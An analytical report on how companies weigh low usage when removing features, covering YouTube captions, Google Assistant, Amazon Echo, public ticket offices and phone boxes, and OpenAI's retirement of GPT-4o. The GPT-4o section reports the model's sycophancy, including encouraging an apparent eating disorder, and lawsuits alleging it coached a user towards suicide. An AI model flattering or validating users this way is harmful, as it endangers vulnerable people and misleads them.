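The scan was also not a random sample. According to Internet Archive's *YouTube Community Contributions* (2020), the software followed links from one video to the next. Its count of items scanned included channels and playlists, which makes the 0.4% too low as a share of videos. On the other hand, about 14% of the videos in the archive came only from lists that volunteers supplied, and the volunteers may well have chosen videos they knew had captions.

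Data Horde thinks the tool was little used because it was hard to find in YouTube's menus. This is plausible but can't be tested with the archive. There is better evidence that YouTube's rules kept usage low. In August 2019, someone used the tool to replace the French title of a video by PewDiePie, one of the site's biggest stars, with an advertisement for another channel. Until then, viewers could approve each other's contributions, so a saboteur with a few spare accounts could approve their own. Afterwards, YouTube required video owners to approve every contribution.

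Many owners never did, according to Data Horde's *The Untold Story of why YouTube is removing Community Contributions*, and submissions piled up. The archive is consistent with this account. It has 127,164 videos with draft captions from viewers, about a third more than the number with published ones, although some drafts must have been unfinished or spam. YouTube's 0.001% counted only channels that had published a contribution, so captions that an owner ignored added nothing to the count, however many deaf viewers were waiting for them.

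### Why YouTube closed the tool

In a notice quoted by The Next Web (2020), YouTube complained of spam and poor submissions and said that "as a result" people rarely used the feature. Jessica Kellgren-Fozard, a deaf British YouTuber quoted by The Limping Chicken, confirmed the abuse, writing that she had seen people use the tool for bullying, but she felt that turning it off completely was an overreaction.

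Keeping viewer-written captions would also have taken work, because YouTube was moving its tools for creators to a new system and would have had to rebuild the feature there. O’Dell (2020), in *Deaf News*, reports that Ariel Bardin of YouTube said skipping this would free staff for other work. The rebuilding would have taken the same effort however few people used the feature, so low use is a fair argument against it. But YouTube's explanation did not estimate that effort, and its usage figures did not measure what the captions were worth to the people who read them.

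Low use was therefore one of several reasons, and partly a result of the others. If YouTube had fixed the approval system in 2016, when campaigners were already complaining about joke captions, the count in 2020 might have been higher, but it might still have been too low to justify the rebuilding.

### What replaced it

Captions that viewers had already published stayed online. For new videos, YouTube promised a better caption editor and a role, due in 2021, that would let channel owners appoint trusted captioners. It also offered free use of the subtitling service Amara to creators who had recently used the old tool on at least three videos. The free period was six months at first and later twelve, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Revamps Auto-Generated Captions, Creator Subtitle Tools As It Nixes Community Contributions* (2020).

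All of these require the creator to act first. Under the old system, a stranger could caption a video without being asked, and the creator only had to approve the captions. Rikki Poynter, a deaf campaigner, pointed out that many disabled creators can neither type captions nor pay for them.

The Verge's *YouTube pulled its community captions feature* reported in 2021 that more creators were writing their own captions, including Jack Edwards, who makes videos about books and had begun captioning all of them that January. The closure may have contributed by drawing attention to captioning. It's hard to know whether creators' captions replaced everything the volunteers would have written, especially in other languages.

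YouTube's accessibility plan for Canada lists captions that creators upload and captions that software generates, but does not mention captions that viewers write. When a creator uploads no captions, deaf viewers depend on the software-generated ones.

### How good automatic captions are now

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (Thompson, Waller and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Gallaudet University asked 216 deaf and hard-of-hearing people to watch clips recorded from live American television with either the broadcaster's captions or automatic ones, each with and without a delay. Viewers rated the broadcaster's and automatic captions similarly.

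However, matching live television is a modest standard. Broadcasters' live captions contain errors and typically arrive 7 to 12 seconds late, and the delay alone made viewing noticeably worse. A volunteer captioning a YouTube video could pause it, replay a sentence and look up a name. The automatic captions in the study also came from a company that supplies broadcasters, not from YouTube.

Another recent experiment, *Lost in Transcription* (2026), did include YouTube. It ran the same recordings, in more than one accent, through seven services and measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Google Meet did worst, averaging 31% even though the recordings were fairly clear. YouTube's rate was lower, but accuracy depended heavily on the service.

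The word error rate has the same flaw as a usage count, because it gives every error equal weight, so leaving out "the" counts the same as leaving out "not". Thompson and colleagues found that the rate tracked viewers' ratings fairly well for television captions but much less well for automatic ones. It also doesn't count errors in punctuation, speaker labels or sound descriptions, which deaf viewers may need to follow a scene. A service could therefore keep lowering its error rate without becoming much more useful to them.

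*Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) cites several studies in which automatic captions were too inaccurate to give deaf readers full access to speech. Some of that research is bound to be out of date. Software is probably a much closer substitute for a volunteer than it was in 2020 when one person is speaking clearly in English, so the continuing loss from the closure is probably smaller for those recordings. The loss is likely to be larger for noisy recordings, group conversations and languages that the software handles badly.

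In January 2026, YouTube disabled another little-used caption feature, a file format that lets creators colour and position their captions and is popular on Japanese and Korean channels. YouTube did not mention low use. 9to5Google's *YouTube has disabled and started removing specialized captions* reports that the stated reason was faults in video playback.

### Using a voice instead of hands

Google Assistant carries out spoken requests on phones, speakers, watches and smart displays. In January 2024, *Changes we're making to Google Assistant* (Dukellis, 2024) announced that Google would drop some "underutilized" features to focus on quality and reliability. The announcement gave no usage figures. Google's help page now lists 15 removals under 2024 and seven undated ones.

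Many of these would trouble almost nobody. Smart speakers lost their stopwatch, for example, but kept their timers. Other removals affected things that people could do by voice instead of by hand:

| Voice command removed | What Google offers instead | Still possible by voice? |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email, or a video or audio message | Make a call or send a text | In part |
| Send a payment, make a reservation or post on social media | Ask Assistant to open the app | Only the first step |
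| Reschedule a calendar event | Schedule a new event | In part |
| Start, pause or stop an activity on two Fitbit watches | Press the buttons on the watch | No |
| Broadcast a message to a family group | Broadcast to devices at home | Only within the home |
| Mark a photo as a favourite or share it (undated) | Use the Google Photos app | No |

For most people, the substitutes take only a few extra seconds. But a substitute that requires pressing a watch button is useless to someone who can't press one. In the rule for keeping a feature, the value of the best substitute (*s*) is therefore almost as high as the feature's own value for the first group and zero for the second person. A usage count adds all their requests together. Google evidently looked for alternatives before making the cuts, which is more than many companies do, but its list doesn't separate alternatives that require hands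 from those that don't.

Google also announced a change to the microphone icon in its search bar. People could previously tap it and ask Assistant to turn on the lights or send a message. It now only runs searches, which Dukellis calls "its most popular use case". This is a clear example of deciding by usage count, but it probably did little harm to people with limited use of their hands, who could still say "Hey Google" without tapping anything.

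Neither the announcement nor the help page mentions disabled users, so the argument that they were harmed is inferred from what the substitutes require, not from reports of actual harm. The argument is strongest for the watches. On a phone, separate accessibility software may be able to press on-screen buttons by voice, which would make losing the payment command less serious.

Of the three companies, Google relied most directly on low use when cutting features. But low use better explains which features Google cut than why it cut any. Google wanted to focus on fewer features, and would presumably have dropped some even if people had used all of them twice as often.

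### Keeping recordings at home

Amazon's Echo speakers normally send what people say to the company's computers for processing. A setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" made the device process the audio itself. Amazon ended the setting on 28 March 2025 and said fewer than 0.03% of customers used it, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*.

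Most customers could not have used the setting. Only three Echo models offered it (the Show 15, the Show 10 and the fourth-generation Dot), and a customer also had to be in the United States and have the device set to English.

To get the share of eligible customers who used the setting, one would divide 0.03% by the share of customers who were eligible. Amazon didn't give the second number, but the effect is easy to see:

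| Customers who could use the setting | Highest possible use among them |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 3% | 1% |
| 0.3% | 10% |

Counting only eligible customers could therefore make the setting look many times more popular, but still not popular. Half of eligible customers could have used it only if fewer than one customer in 1,600 was eligible. Interest was probably low even among people who had the choice, perhaps because those who worry most about recordings don't buy smart speakers. Amazon at least knew who the setting's users were, since it emailed them, whereas Chrome's count misses people who don't report their usage.

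Amazon's main explanation was that it was adding generative AI features to Alexa, its voice assistant, and that these need more computing power than the devices have. The company said it was focusing on the privacy controls that customers use most and that work with the new features. PC Gamer's *Don't panic! The 'Do Not Send Voice Recordings' option Amazon just removed* describes the change as minor and mostly sensible, because few such devices can process speech well on their own.

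Amazon moved the affected customers to another setting, "Don't save recordings", under which the company still receives the audio but doesn't keep it. This removes most of the risk that a thief or a court will obtain old recordings, but it doesn't help a therapist who sees patients at home and doesn't want any audio to leave the room.

The setting would have conflicted with cloud-based AI just as much if ten times as many people had used it. But Amazon could have kept the old local system running for customers who preferred it to the new features, and with so few of them, that was a poor use of money. A setting that 20% of customers relied on would have been much harder to drop.

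### What the European Accessibility Act requires

A law can protect access for disabled people no matter how few of them appear in usage data. The European Accessibility Act (*Directive (EU) 2019/882*, 2019) has applied since 28 June 2025. It covers specified products and services, including computers, smartphones, cash machines, e-readers, phone services, banking and online shops. Service companies with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets are exempt.

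The Act mostly requires results rather than particular features. A product that gives information by sound must also give it in some other way, and one that people operate by hand must offer an alternative to fine finger movements. A company can drop a voice command if disabled people can still operate the product another way. If the command was their only way, removing it could break the law, since companies must take accessibility into account when they change what they offer.

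Low use of an accessibility feature is not a defence in itself. A company can claim an exemption if the requirements would be a disproportionate burden, but it has to weigh its costs against the benefit to disabled people and document the result. One factor in this test is "the amount and frequency of use", which refers to use of the product or service, not of its accessibility features. A video service watched by millions would therefore count as heavily used even if hardly anyone pressed its caption button. Under the Act, lack of priority, time or knowledge is also not a legitimate reason, so a wish to put staff on other projects wouldn't be enough.

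Even so, the Act probably wouldn't have prevented any of the three removals had it applied at the time. It requires services that give access to television and similar programmes to pass on the subtitles programme makers supply, but it doesn't require anyone to write new ones. It also excludes third-party content that a company doesn't fund, develop or control, such as most YouTube videos.

It is less clear whether the Act prohibits Google's cuts. The Act covers smartphones and their operating systems, but it would allow Google to remove a command for sending payments if the phone remained usable in another way. It may not cover smart speakers at all. Accessible.org's *EAA Scope* counts them as equipment for making calls, but the Act refers to equipment that people will foreseeably use *primarily* for communication, and many owners use a speaker mostly for music and timers.

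The Echo setting was never available in Europe. The Act's privacy rule protects people while they use accessibility features, but it doesn't give anyone a general right to keep recordings at home.

Early court cases have tested whether disabled people can use a company's website, not whether the company may withdraw a feature. In mid-2026, a French court gave the supermarket chain Carrefour six months to make its website and app accessible, with a penalty for each day of delay, according to Wilson (2026), in *EAA*. Carrefour had argued that it already met 71% of the French standard. The court essentially ruled that people had to be able to use the site, whatever progress the company had made. This is a sensible way to treat an average, because a shop that passes 71% of the checks may still have a payment page that a blind customer can't complete.

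Disability groups lost their case against another chain, Auchan. The court called the site's accessibility "fairly low" but applied an older French law that covers only companies with revenue of at least €250 million. The groups have appealed. Enforcement is therefore still uncertain, even for basic problems that are much easier to prove than the harm from a missing voice command.

### Why protests can't give a rate

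More than 500,000 people signed a petition against the closure of YouTube's caption tool. Deaf viewers had well-known campaigners, charities and a news blog to publicise their objections. People who can't type and relied on voice commands to reschedule meetings are more scattered, and may not have known that others had the same problem. Cases like these become known when somebody notices a loss, connects it to a decision and complains enough to get a journalist's attention.

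This makes it impossible to tell from news reports how often removals do serious harm. Suppose companies remove 1,000 features. In one scenario, 20 of the removals badly hurt someone, and half of those lead to a public protest. In another, 200 of them badly hurt someone, but only one in twenty of those leads to a protest. Newspapers would report ten harmful removals in both scenarios, although the true rate is 2% in the first and 20% in the second.

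The bias can go in either direction. Harm to isolated people goes unreported, which makes removals look safer than they are, but harmless removals also go unreported, so anyone who reads only about the failures will think removals are more dangerous than they are. A large protest also doesn't necessarily mean the harm is severe, since signing a petition takes a minute and a sympathetic stranger's signature counts as much as a deaf viewer's.

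A better starting point is a complete list of removals, including those nobody protested. Google's help page is close to such a list for one product. A researcher could show all 22 items to a group of people who operate their devices by voice, and ask which commands they had used and how they manage now. That would give a rate of loss for at least one assistant and one kind of disability, and it would include losses that newspapers didn't report.

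## ChatGPT: a retired model and rare crisis conversations

OpenAI has treated two rare uses of ChatGPT in opposite ways. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o, an older model that 0.1% of users still chose each day. A few months earlier it had brought in more than 170 clinicians to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in crisis, although only about 0.15% of users show signs of planning suicide in a given week. The two percentages are close, so something other than frequency must explain the difference.

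### Removed, restored, retired

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. According to the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), each account lost the older models as soon as it received GPT-5. Many users protested, and within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. He added that the company "will watch usage to determine how long to support it", and later said it would give plenty of notice if it decided to retire the model.

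GPT-4o was the model most people were using when OpenAI first removed it, so low use can't explain that removal. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the aim was to spare ordinary users from having to choose between models. "It definitely wasn't a cost thing," he said in an interview published as *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*.

OpenAI's public explanation for the second removal did include a usage count. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February because its replacements had improved and only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This gave users 15 days' notice, which most people would not consider plenty.

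### Who the 0.1% were

The number of people this percentage represents is uncertain. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, puts it at about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users. That assumption looks low for a service with over 800 million weekly users. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal story, suggests hundreds of thousands.

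A daily figure also misses people who used the model less than daily. If the typical GPT-4o user chose it two days a week, 0.1% on an average day would mean 0.35% over the week.

Most users couldn't choose GPT-4o. It was available only to people paying at least $20 a month, who had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. If 5% of users were paying, the 0.1% who chose it would be 2% of those with access.

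The submenu probably lowered the count too, since few people change a default. Before GPT-5, subscribers who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, had to select one, and only 7% of Plus subscribers used one on a given day. The share rose to 24% after the release of GPT-5, which could switch to reasoning by itself, according to figures from Altman in another post by Willison (2025).

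Still, the 0.1% is better evidence of low demand than Amazon's figure for its Echo privacy setting. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, so most long-standing subscribers had used it and knew what they were giving up. If 5% of users were paying, 98% of those subscribers chose another model on a typical day, so most people with a choice had evidently switched. Those who kept returning to the submenu must have had a fairly strong preference.

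OpenAI had also made GPT-4o less attractive to some of its users. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model even when the user had selected GPT-4o. In a survey by two campaigners for the model, described below, 80% of 129 former users gave this switching as their main reason for leaving. The survey can't show how many people left in total, but the January count excluded anyone who had.

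### The case for retirement

OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers preferred its warmth and needed time to move their work to another model. It then used their feedback to develop GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendly style and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the replies are. After making those improvements, it wanted to concentrate on the models most people use.

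This argument is reasonable, because every extra model needs testing, maintenance and safety work, which takes time away from the model that nearly everyone uses. But the replacements didn't offer much stability. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 itself left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, 26 days after GPT-4o.

People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and wanted to move users to safer models. The announcement also left out this reason. It may have been the main one, in which case the low count only made the retirement easier. Turley's remark about cost was only about the first removal, and OpenAI gave no estimate of what keeping the model would have cost in 2026.

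Programmers could still reach a version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use its models, and some users tried to build replacements that way. The API version closest to the one in ChatGPT closed on 17 February, leaving a version from November 2024 that no longer changes. API access was a partial substitute for people with technical skills, but probably not for other users.

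### What the protesters said

The largest study of the protest is by Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, who collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from August 2025 to March 2026. An AI model sorted them by content. About 23,000 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards two categories:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
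| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of conversation | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25% |
| Practical support and a shared working history | 11% |

Posts at the start of the protest also expressed attachment more often than practical dependence. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and some did both. One person who ran a creative business called the sudden loss a huge blow.

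In a sample of 150 posts from the first two days, *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones.

Some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change. In Lai's sample, 28% of posts that mentioned losing a choice also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. Among posts in Wu's sample that made a demand, slightly more asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility (46%) than asked for continued access to GPT-4o (42%). A longer transition might have addressed part of that complaint even if OpenAI had still retired the model.

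None of these studies can show what GPT-4o users in general thought. People who use a campaign's hashtag mostly support the campaign, and users who switched happily had little reason to post. The posts in Wu's study came from 6,270 accounts, an average of nearly ten each. Even if every account belonged to a different daily GPT-4o user, that would be about 6% of the lowest estimate of daily users.

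The percentages within Wu's sample are also provisional. The reliability tests so far cover only the reasons, in 200 posts. A human coder and a majority of five AI models agreed moderately to well on the main reasons, scoring 0.52 to 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Complaints did appear outside the campaign. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), which studied Reddit posts about several model releases, quotes a user who had valued GPT-4o's criticism of their fiction and thought GPT-5 only pretended to have read the story. This user was complaining about poor work, which a friendlier tone wouldn't fix.

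### Evidence on disabled users

The strongest argument for GPT-4o is that some disabled people depended on it. In *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey*, Duchesne and Xu (2025) questioned 645 people, most of them current or former users of the model. Among users with a disability or health condition, 65% called GPT-4o a significant or essential aid. Many autistic users said its predictable replies helped them process information or prepare for social situations.

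Duchesne and Xu are open about belonging to the campaign and benefiting from the model. They recruited people through the hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT, and they warn against applying the results to ordinary users.

In the survey, about 90% of current GPT-4o users with a condition had looked for a replacement that met their needs, and 95% of those had failed to find one. But people who found a good replacement were likely to stop using GPT-4o, which would remove them from this group. Among 47 former users who had used it mainly for accessibility, 34% had found a suitable alternative, compared with 5% of the current users who had looked for one.

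Duchesne and Xu also compare the model's apparent benefit with that of antidepressants, but the survey can't support this comparison. Respondents rated their lives before and during their use of GPT-4o from memory, when they were trying to save the model, and there was no comparison group. Antidepressant trials compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who took a placebo.

Research unconnected with the campaign supports part of the argument. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reviews studies in which blind people, autistic workers and people with other disabilities relied heavily on chatbots. In one, an autistic worker called a chatbot the only thing they could trust for help with communication. The studies also found frequent errors and condescending replies. They show that chatbots can help disabled people a great deal, but judging the retirement requires knowing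 how much more GPT-4o helped them than its successors do.

OpenAI could have investigated this by asking disabled subscribers to try GPT-5.2 on their own tasks before the retirement. In a follow-up to the campaigners' survey, all 80 people who had tried it as a replacement said it didn't meet their needs. Their agreement is hard to interpret because they were recruited through a campaign, but it would have been a good reason to test a less partisan group.

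### When attachment is part of the harm

Critics of GPT-4o accept that people were attached to it, and see that attachment as part of the problem. The model was prone to sycophancy, meaning it tended to agree with users and flatter them even when they were wrong. According to To Vima, OpenAI had trained updates to the model on millions of users' choices between pairs of answers. This kind of pooled feedback can reward whatever pleases people in the moment.

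In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update because it had made ChatGPT's flattery too extreme. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for encouragement, and it replied with slogans celebrating hunger. The earlier version that OpenAI restored was still sycophantic.

By February 2026, a California judge had agreed to combine 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. One suit alleged that GPT-4o had coached a user towards suicide. A man in Arizona credited the same model with talking him out of an attempt. Both accounts may be true, but they don't show how often the model helped or harmed suicidal users.

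The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots and says most involve GPT-4o. This is worrying, but GPT-4o would probably account for most of the cases even if every model were equally risky, because it was the default model on the most popular chatbot for well over a year.

A person can be strongly attached to something that is bad for them, like the student who would prefer a world without TikTok but can't leave it. Attachment to a chatbot may also weaken the user's judgment, because a model that always agrees with the user will agree that the relationship is healthy. Naito adds that once people see a model as a companion, they may experience a safety fix as an injury to someone they love, so users could defend the most dangerous models most fiercely.

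*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested the common complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. The researchers ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each on GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and a third model, and an AI judge scored every reply out of 10. Average empathy was almost the same, at 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. But GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis, scoring 9.20 to GPT-4o's 8.41. Early in a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

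The newer model wasn't safer in every way. It more often gave advice that the researchers thought people should get from a professional. In a conversation about panic attacks, it scored 7.64 for safe advice, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o.

The test weakens the claim that GPT-4o was uniquely caring, but it doesn't show that users imagined the difference. Scripted conversations can't reproduce months of shared history, and an AI judge may not detect the humour or rhythm that people missed. GPT-5-mini is also smaller than the models OpenAI offered subscribers as replacements.

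Harm to a few people can outweigh a benefit to many, even within a group this small. Suppose 99,000 people each gained $20 a month from GPT-4o compared with the next best model, and 1,000 people each suffered harm equivalent to $5,000 a month. The gains would total about $2 million and the harm $5 million, so retiring the model would be right even though 99% of its users would be worse off. If only 100 people suffered that harm, the total harm would be $500,000, and there would be a good case for keeping the model and protecting those people another way.

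No one has measured the real numbers. A survey of how upset people are wouldn't provide them, since people may be as upset at losing a harmful habit as a useful aid. OpenAI could have retired the model for a random half of its users first, then asked both halves a few months later about their sleep, work and friendships. If the people who lost it were doing worse, the protest would be much stronger evidence that the model was valuable.

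### Conversations about suicide and psychosis

In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how often people in crisis use ChatGPT. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, applied the first rate to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, which gives 1.2 million people. The second rate would give 560,000.

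These estimates are less certain than a count of how many people select a model, because software has to infer a crisis from what someone writes. Suppose 1,000 people in a million are planning suicide, and the software detects 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 6 in every 10,000 of the others, that adds about 600 people, and the estimate is 0.15% instead of the true 0.1%. OpenAI warns that small changes in method can shift its figures considerably.

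OpenAI had already admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards sometimes failed and that its software could underestimate how serious a message was. It said it was working to make protections more reliable in long conversations. In September it began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which follows safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

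The clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated replies and helped define what a good response is. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT to recognise distress, avoid confirming delusions and direct people towards human help. It also added a third target, emotional reliance, meaning signs of attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of other people, wellbeing or obligations. The share of weekly users showing these signs was also about 0.15%.

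OpenAI didn't rely on ordinary traffic to check the results, since a random sample would contain few crises. It built tests of more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each problem, which gave rare cases a weight they would never have in a usage count. It reported these improvements:

| Problem | Fall in poor replies in real use | Fall in poor replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Good replies on the hard test, before and after |
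|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The "before" scores are for an earlier version of GPT-5, so the default model was still handling many of the hardest conversations badly after it replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI reported the results from real use only as relative changes, so a 65% fall could mean that poor replies dropped from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. If each of the 1.2 million people a week had even a 1% chance of a poor reply, about 12,000 of them would get one.

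OpenAI also judged itself by a standard it had set, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The crisis scores in Keeman and Keeman's later test provide some outside evidence of the improvement. But all these figures measure what ChatGPT wrote, not whether fewer people came to harm.

### Why OpenAI treated them differently

Severity is the most obvious reason. A bad reply to someone planning suicide can contribute to a death, while losing a favourite model is usually much less serious, though some users and clinicians feared it could cause serious distress. OpenAI said it started with psychosis and mania because their symptoms are so intense and because they are relatively common among mental health emergencies. Frequency therefore influenced which emergencies OpenAI addressed first, and people with rarer ones may have had to wait.

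OpenAI could end the use of GPT-4o by removing it from a menu, but it couldn't stop people from coming to ChatGPT in despair. If it had done nothing, ChatGPT would have kept answering them, often badly. Better crisis training also improved the default model for everyone who might one day need help in a crisis, whereas work on GPT-4o would have helped only the people who still chose it.

Legal risk gave OpenAI a reason for both decisions. KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm* noted that the company's crisis work in autumn 2025 followed a lawsuit by the family of a boy who had died. Lawyers suing OpenAI credit their cases with hastening GPT-4o's retirement. Outsiders cannot tell how much the company would have done without the lawsuits. It already tested its models for suicide and self-harm before the October changes, but it added psychosis, mania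 and emotional reliance to its standard tests only with those changes.

Public attention explains less. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how quickly Altman gave in to the first protest, but the second failed despite more than 20,000 petition signatures. By then OpenAI had replacements it considered good enough, could cite a low usage figure, and faced more than a dozen lawsuits.

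The two decisions also affected some of the same people. When ChatGPT detected an emotional conversation, it could switch a user from GPT-4o to another model just when they most wanted GPT-4o. In Duchesne and Xu's survey, 55% of current users with a disability or health condition said that concerns about this switching had kept them from getting necessary support at a critical moment, compared with 35% of other users. The sample is biased, but the complaint is plausible, because software that looks for rare crises will also flag many people who aren't in one. OpenAI's October results include no estimate of how often that happened.

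## Public services: English ticket offices and British phone boxes

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o without anyone's permission, but a train company that wants to close a ticket office in England must first consult the public and a passenger watchdog. The phone company BT may not remove certain phone boxes, however few calls people make from them. Use of both services had fallen far, and the operators had good reasons to want to spend less, but the rules required them to meet criteria other than low use.

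### One ticket in eight

In July 2023, 13 train companies announced plans to close most station ticket offices in England. Railway Gazette gives these figures from their trade body, the Rail Delivery Group:

| Where people bought tickets | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket offices | 24% | 12% |
| Ticket machines | 16% | 12% |
| Online | 34% | 50% |

Other ways of paying made up the remaining 26% in both years. Ticket offices still handled one purchase in eight, so their use was not rare, but their share had halved in three years, and the companies could reasonably expect it to keep falling.

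The figure is a share of tickets, though, and frequent travellers buy more tickets. Suppose one commuter buys 200 tickets a year online and ten occasional travellers each buy two at the window. The ticket office then sells 9% of the tickets but serves ten of the eleven customers.

Sales figures also leave out much of what the staff did, such as finding a new route for a stranded passenger. According to Rosenberg (2023), of the watchdog London TravelWatch, passengers went to ticket offices for help planning journeys, for news during disruption and for local directions. Staff also explained a complicated fares system, helped disabled passengers and opened facilities such as toilets.

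Ticket machines could replace only part of this. London TravelWatch asked whether the machines would have induction loops for deaf passengers, working voice functions, and the ability to take both cash and cards. A blind passenger may be unable to use a touchscreen that doesn't speak. As with Google's voice commands, a substitute that slows most people by a few seconds can be useless to others.

### Moving staff out from behind the glass

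The companies wanted to move staff out from behind the glass and closer to passengers. This makes sense if most people buy online, because a clerk at a quiet window could be helping someone use a machine or board a train. Transport Focus, the watchdog for stations outside the London area, supported the principle at some stations. It also accepted in its *Ticket office consultation* (2023) that the railways were under extreme financial pressure.

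However, it is hard to save much money this way without losing some of the help. Most of the cost of a ticket office is presumably wages, so the company saves little if the clerk moves to the platform and works the same hours. Employing fewer people saves more, but a wheelchair user may then arrive when nobody is there.

Many of the original proposals cut staffing hours significantly. Railway Gazette reported that people in the industry were unsure whether the Treasury wanted job cuts or only a change in how staff worked. It also reported that the companies couldn't give London TravelWatch details of the net financial benefit. To apply the rule for keeping a feature, the companies had a figure for use but none for the money that closure would save.

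### What the watchdogs asked

An industry rulebook, the Ticketing and Settlement Agreement, sets two tests for a major change to ticket office hours. The change must improve service quality, cost-effectiveness or both, and the public must still have "widespread and easy access" to tickets and other rail products. If a watchdog thinks a plan fails either test, it can object. The company must then withdraw the plan or refer it to the transport secretary for a decision.

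Neither test includes the number of tickets an office sells. Low sales can support an argument about cost, but they don't show that people can easily get tickets elsewhere.

Transport Focus published six criteria for applying the tests. Passengers had to be able to:

- buy the right ticket easily, including with cash or without a smartphone
- get timely and reliable assistance
- get information, including during disruption
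- feel safe
- use facilities such as lifts and toilets
- avoid a penalty if the station couldn't sell them the ticket they needed

The consultation began on 5 July and was due to last 21 days. After complaints that this was too short, and that disabled people lacked information in formats they could use, the companies extended it to 1 September. Transport Focus received 585,178 responses and London TravelWatch received 232,795. Allowing for people who wrote to both, the total was about 750,000. Of the responses to Transport Focus, 99.7% were objections and 721 supported the plans.

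These numbers are a poor measure of harm, for the same reasons that the petition over YouTube's captions was. The RMT rail union and the campaign network Organise supplied template messages, and one person could object separately to every company. In a follow-up survey of 4,156 respondents, almost half were over 65, one in five had a condition that limited their daily activities, and about 3% had a visual impairment.

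The content of the responses was more useful than their number. Most companies went back to their existing staffing hours, and many promised ways to handle cash and refunds. The companies also proposed "welcome points", fixed places in a station where anyone needing help could go first. Transport Focus saw merit in the idea but wanted the companies to test it at different types of station before closing any ticket offices.

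On 31 October 2023, both watchdogs objected to every proposal. Transport Focus found that the plans from Great Western Railway and TransPennine Express met most of its criteria. But nobody had tested the welcome points, set limits on queues at ticket machines or decided how to monitor the effects. Closing the offices could also have ended the duty to consult on later staff cuts, even though consultation had just improved the plans.

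The government asked the companies to withdraw their proposals the same day. The watchdogs could not have blocked the plans on their own, because the companies could have referred them to the transport secretary, who could have approved them. Neil Middleton of the campaign group Railfuture said the companies had been following very detailed instructions. If so, the government would have been judging its own plan, and public anger, as well as the criteria, probably influenced the outcome.

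The withdrawal kept the offices open but did not establish which were worth their cost. Some closures might have been sensible, especially where staff would have stayed all day. In December 2023, Rosenberg thought the issue might not be settled for some time because reforms to fares and ticket sales were still under way.

### Few calls, some of them urgent

Calls from British phone boxes fell from about 800 million minutes in 2002 to 4 million in 2021/22, mainly because people had mobile phones. When BT still had about 40,000 boxes, nobody made calls from a third of them, according to BBC News' *BT to scrap half of the UK's remaining telephone boxes*. BT then removed nearly 20,000 between 2017 and 2020, and by 2020 only about 9% of boxes had gone a year without a call. The usage count had evidently helped BT find boxes that nobody would miss.

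Some of the remaining calls were important. The *Review of the telephony universal service obligation* (2022), by the communications regulator Ofcom, reports about 5 million calls from BT's phone boxes in 2019/20. In the year to May 2020, 144,000 calls went to the emergency services, about 26,000 to the children's helpline Childline, and 21,000 to Samaritans, a helpline for people in distress.

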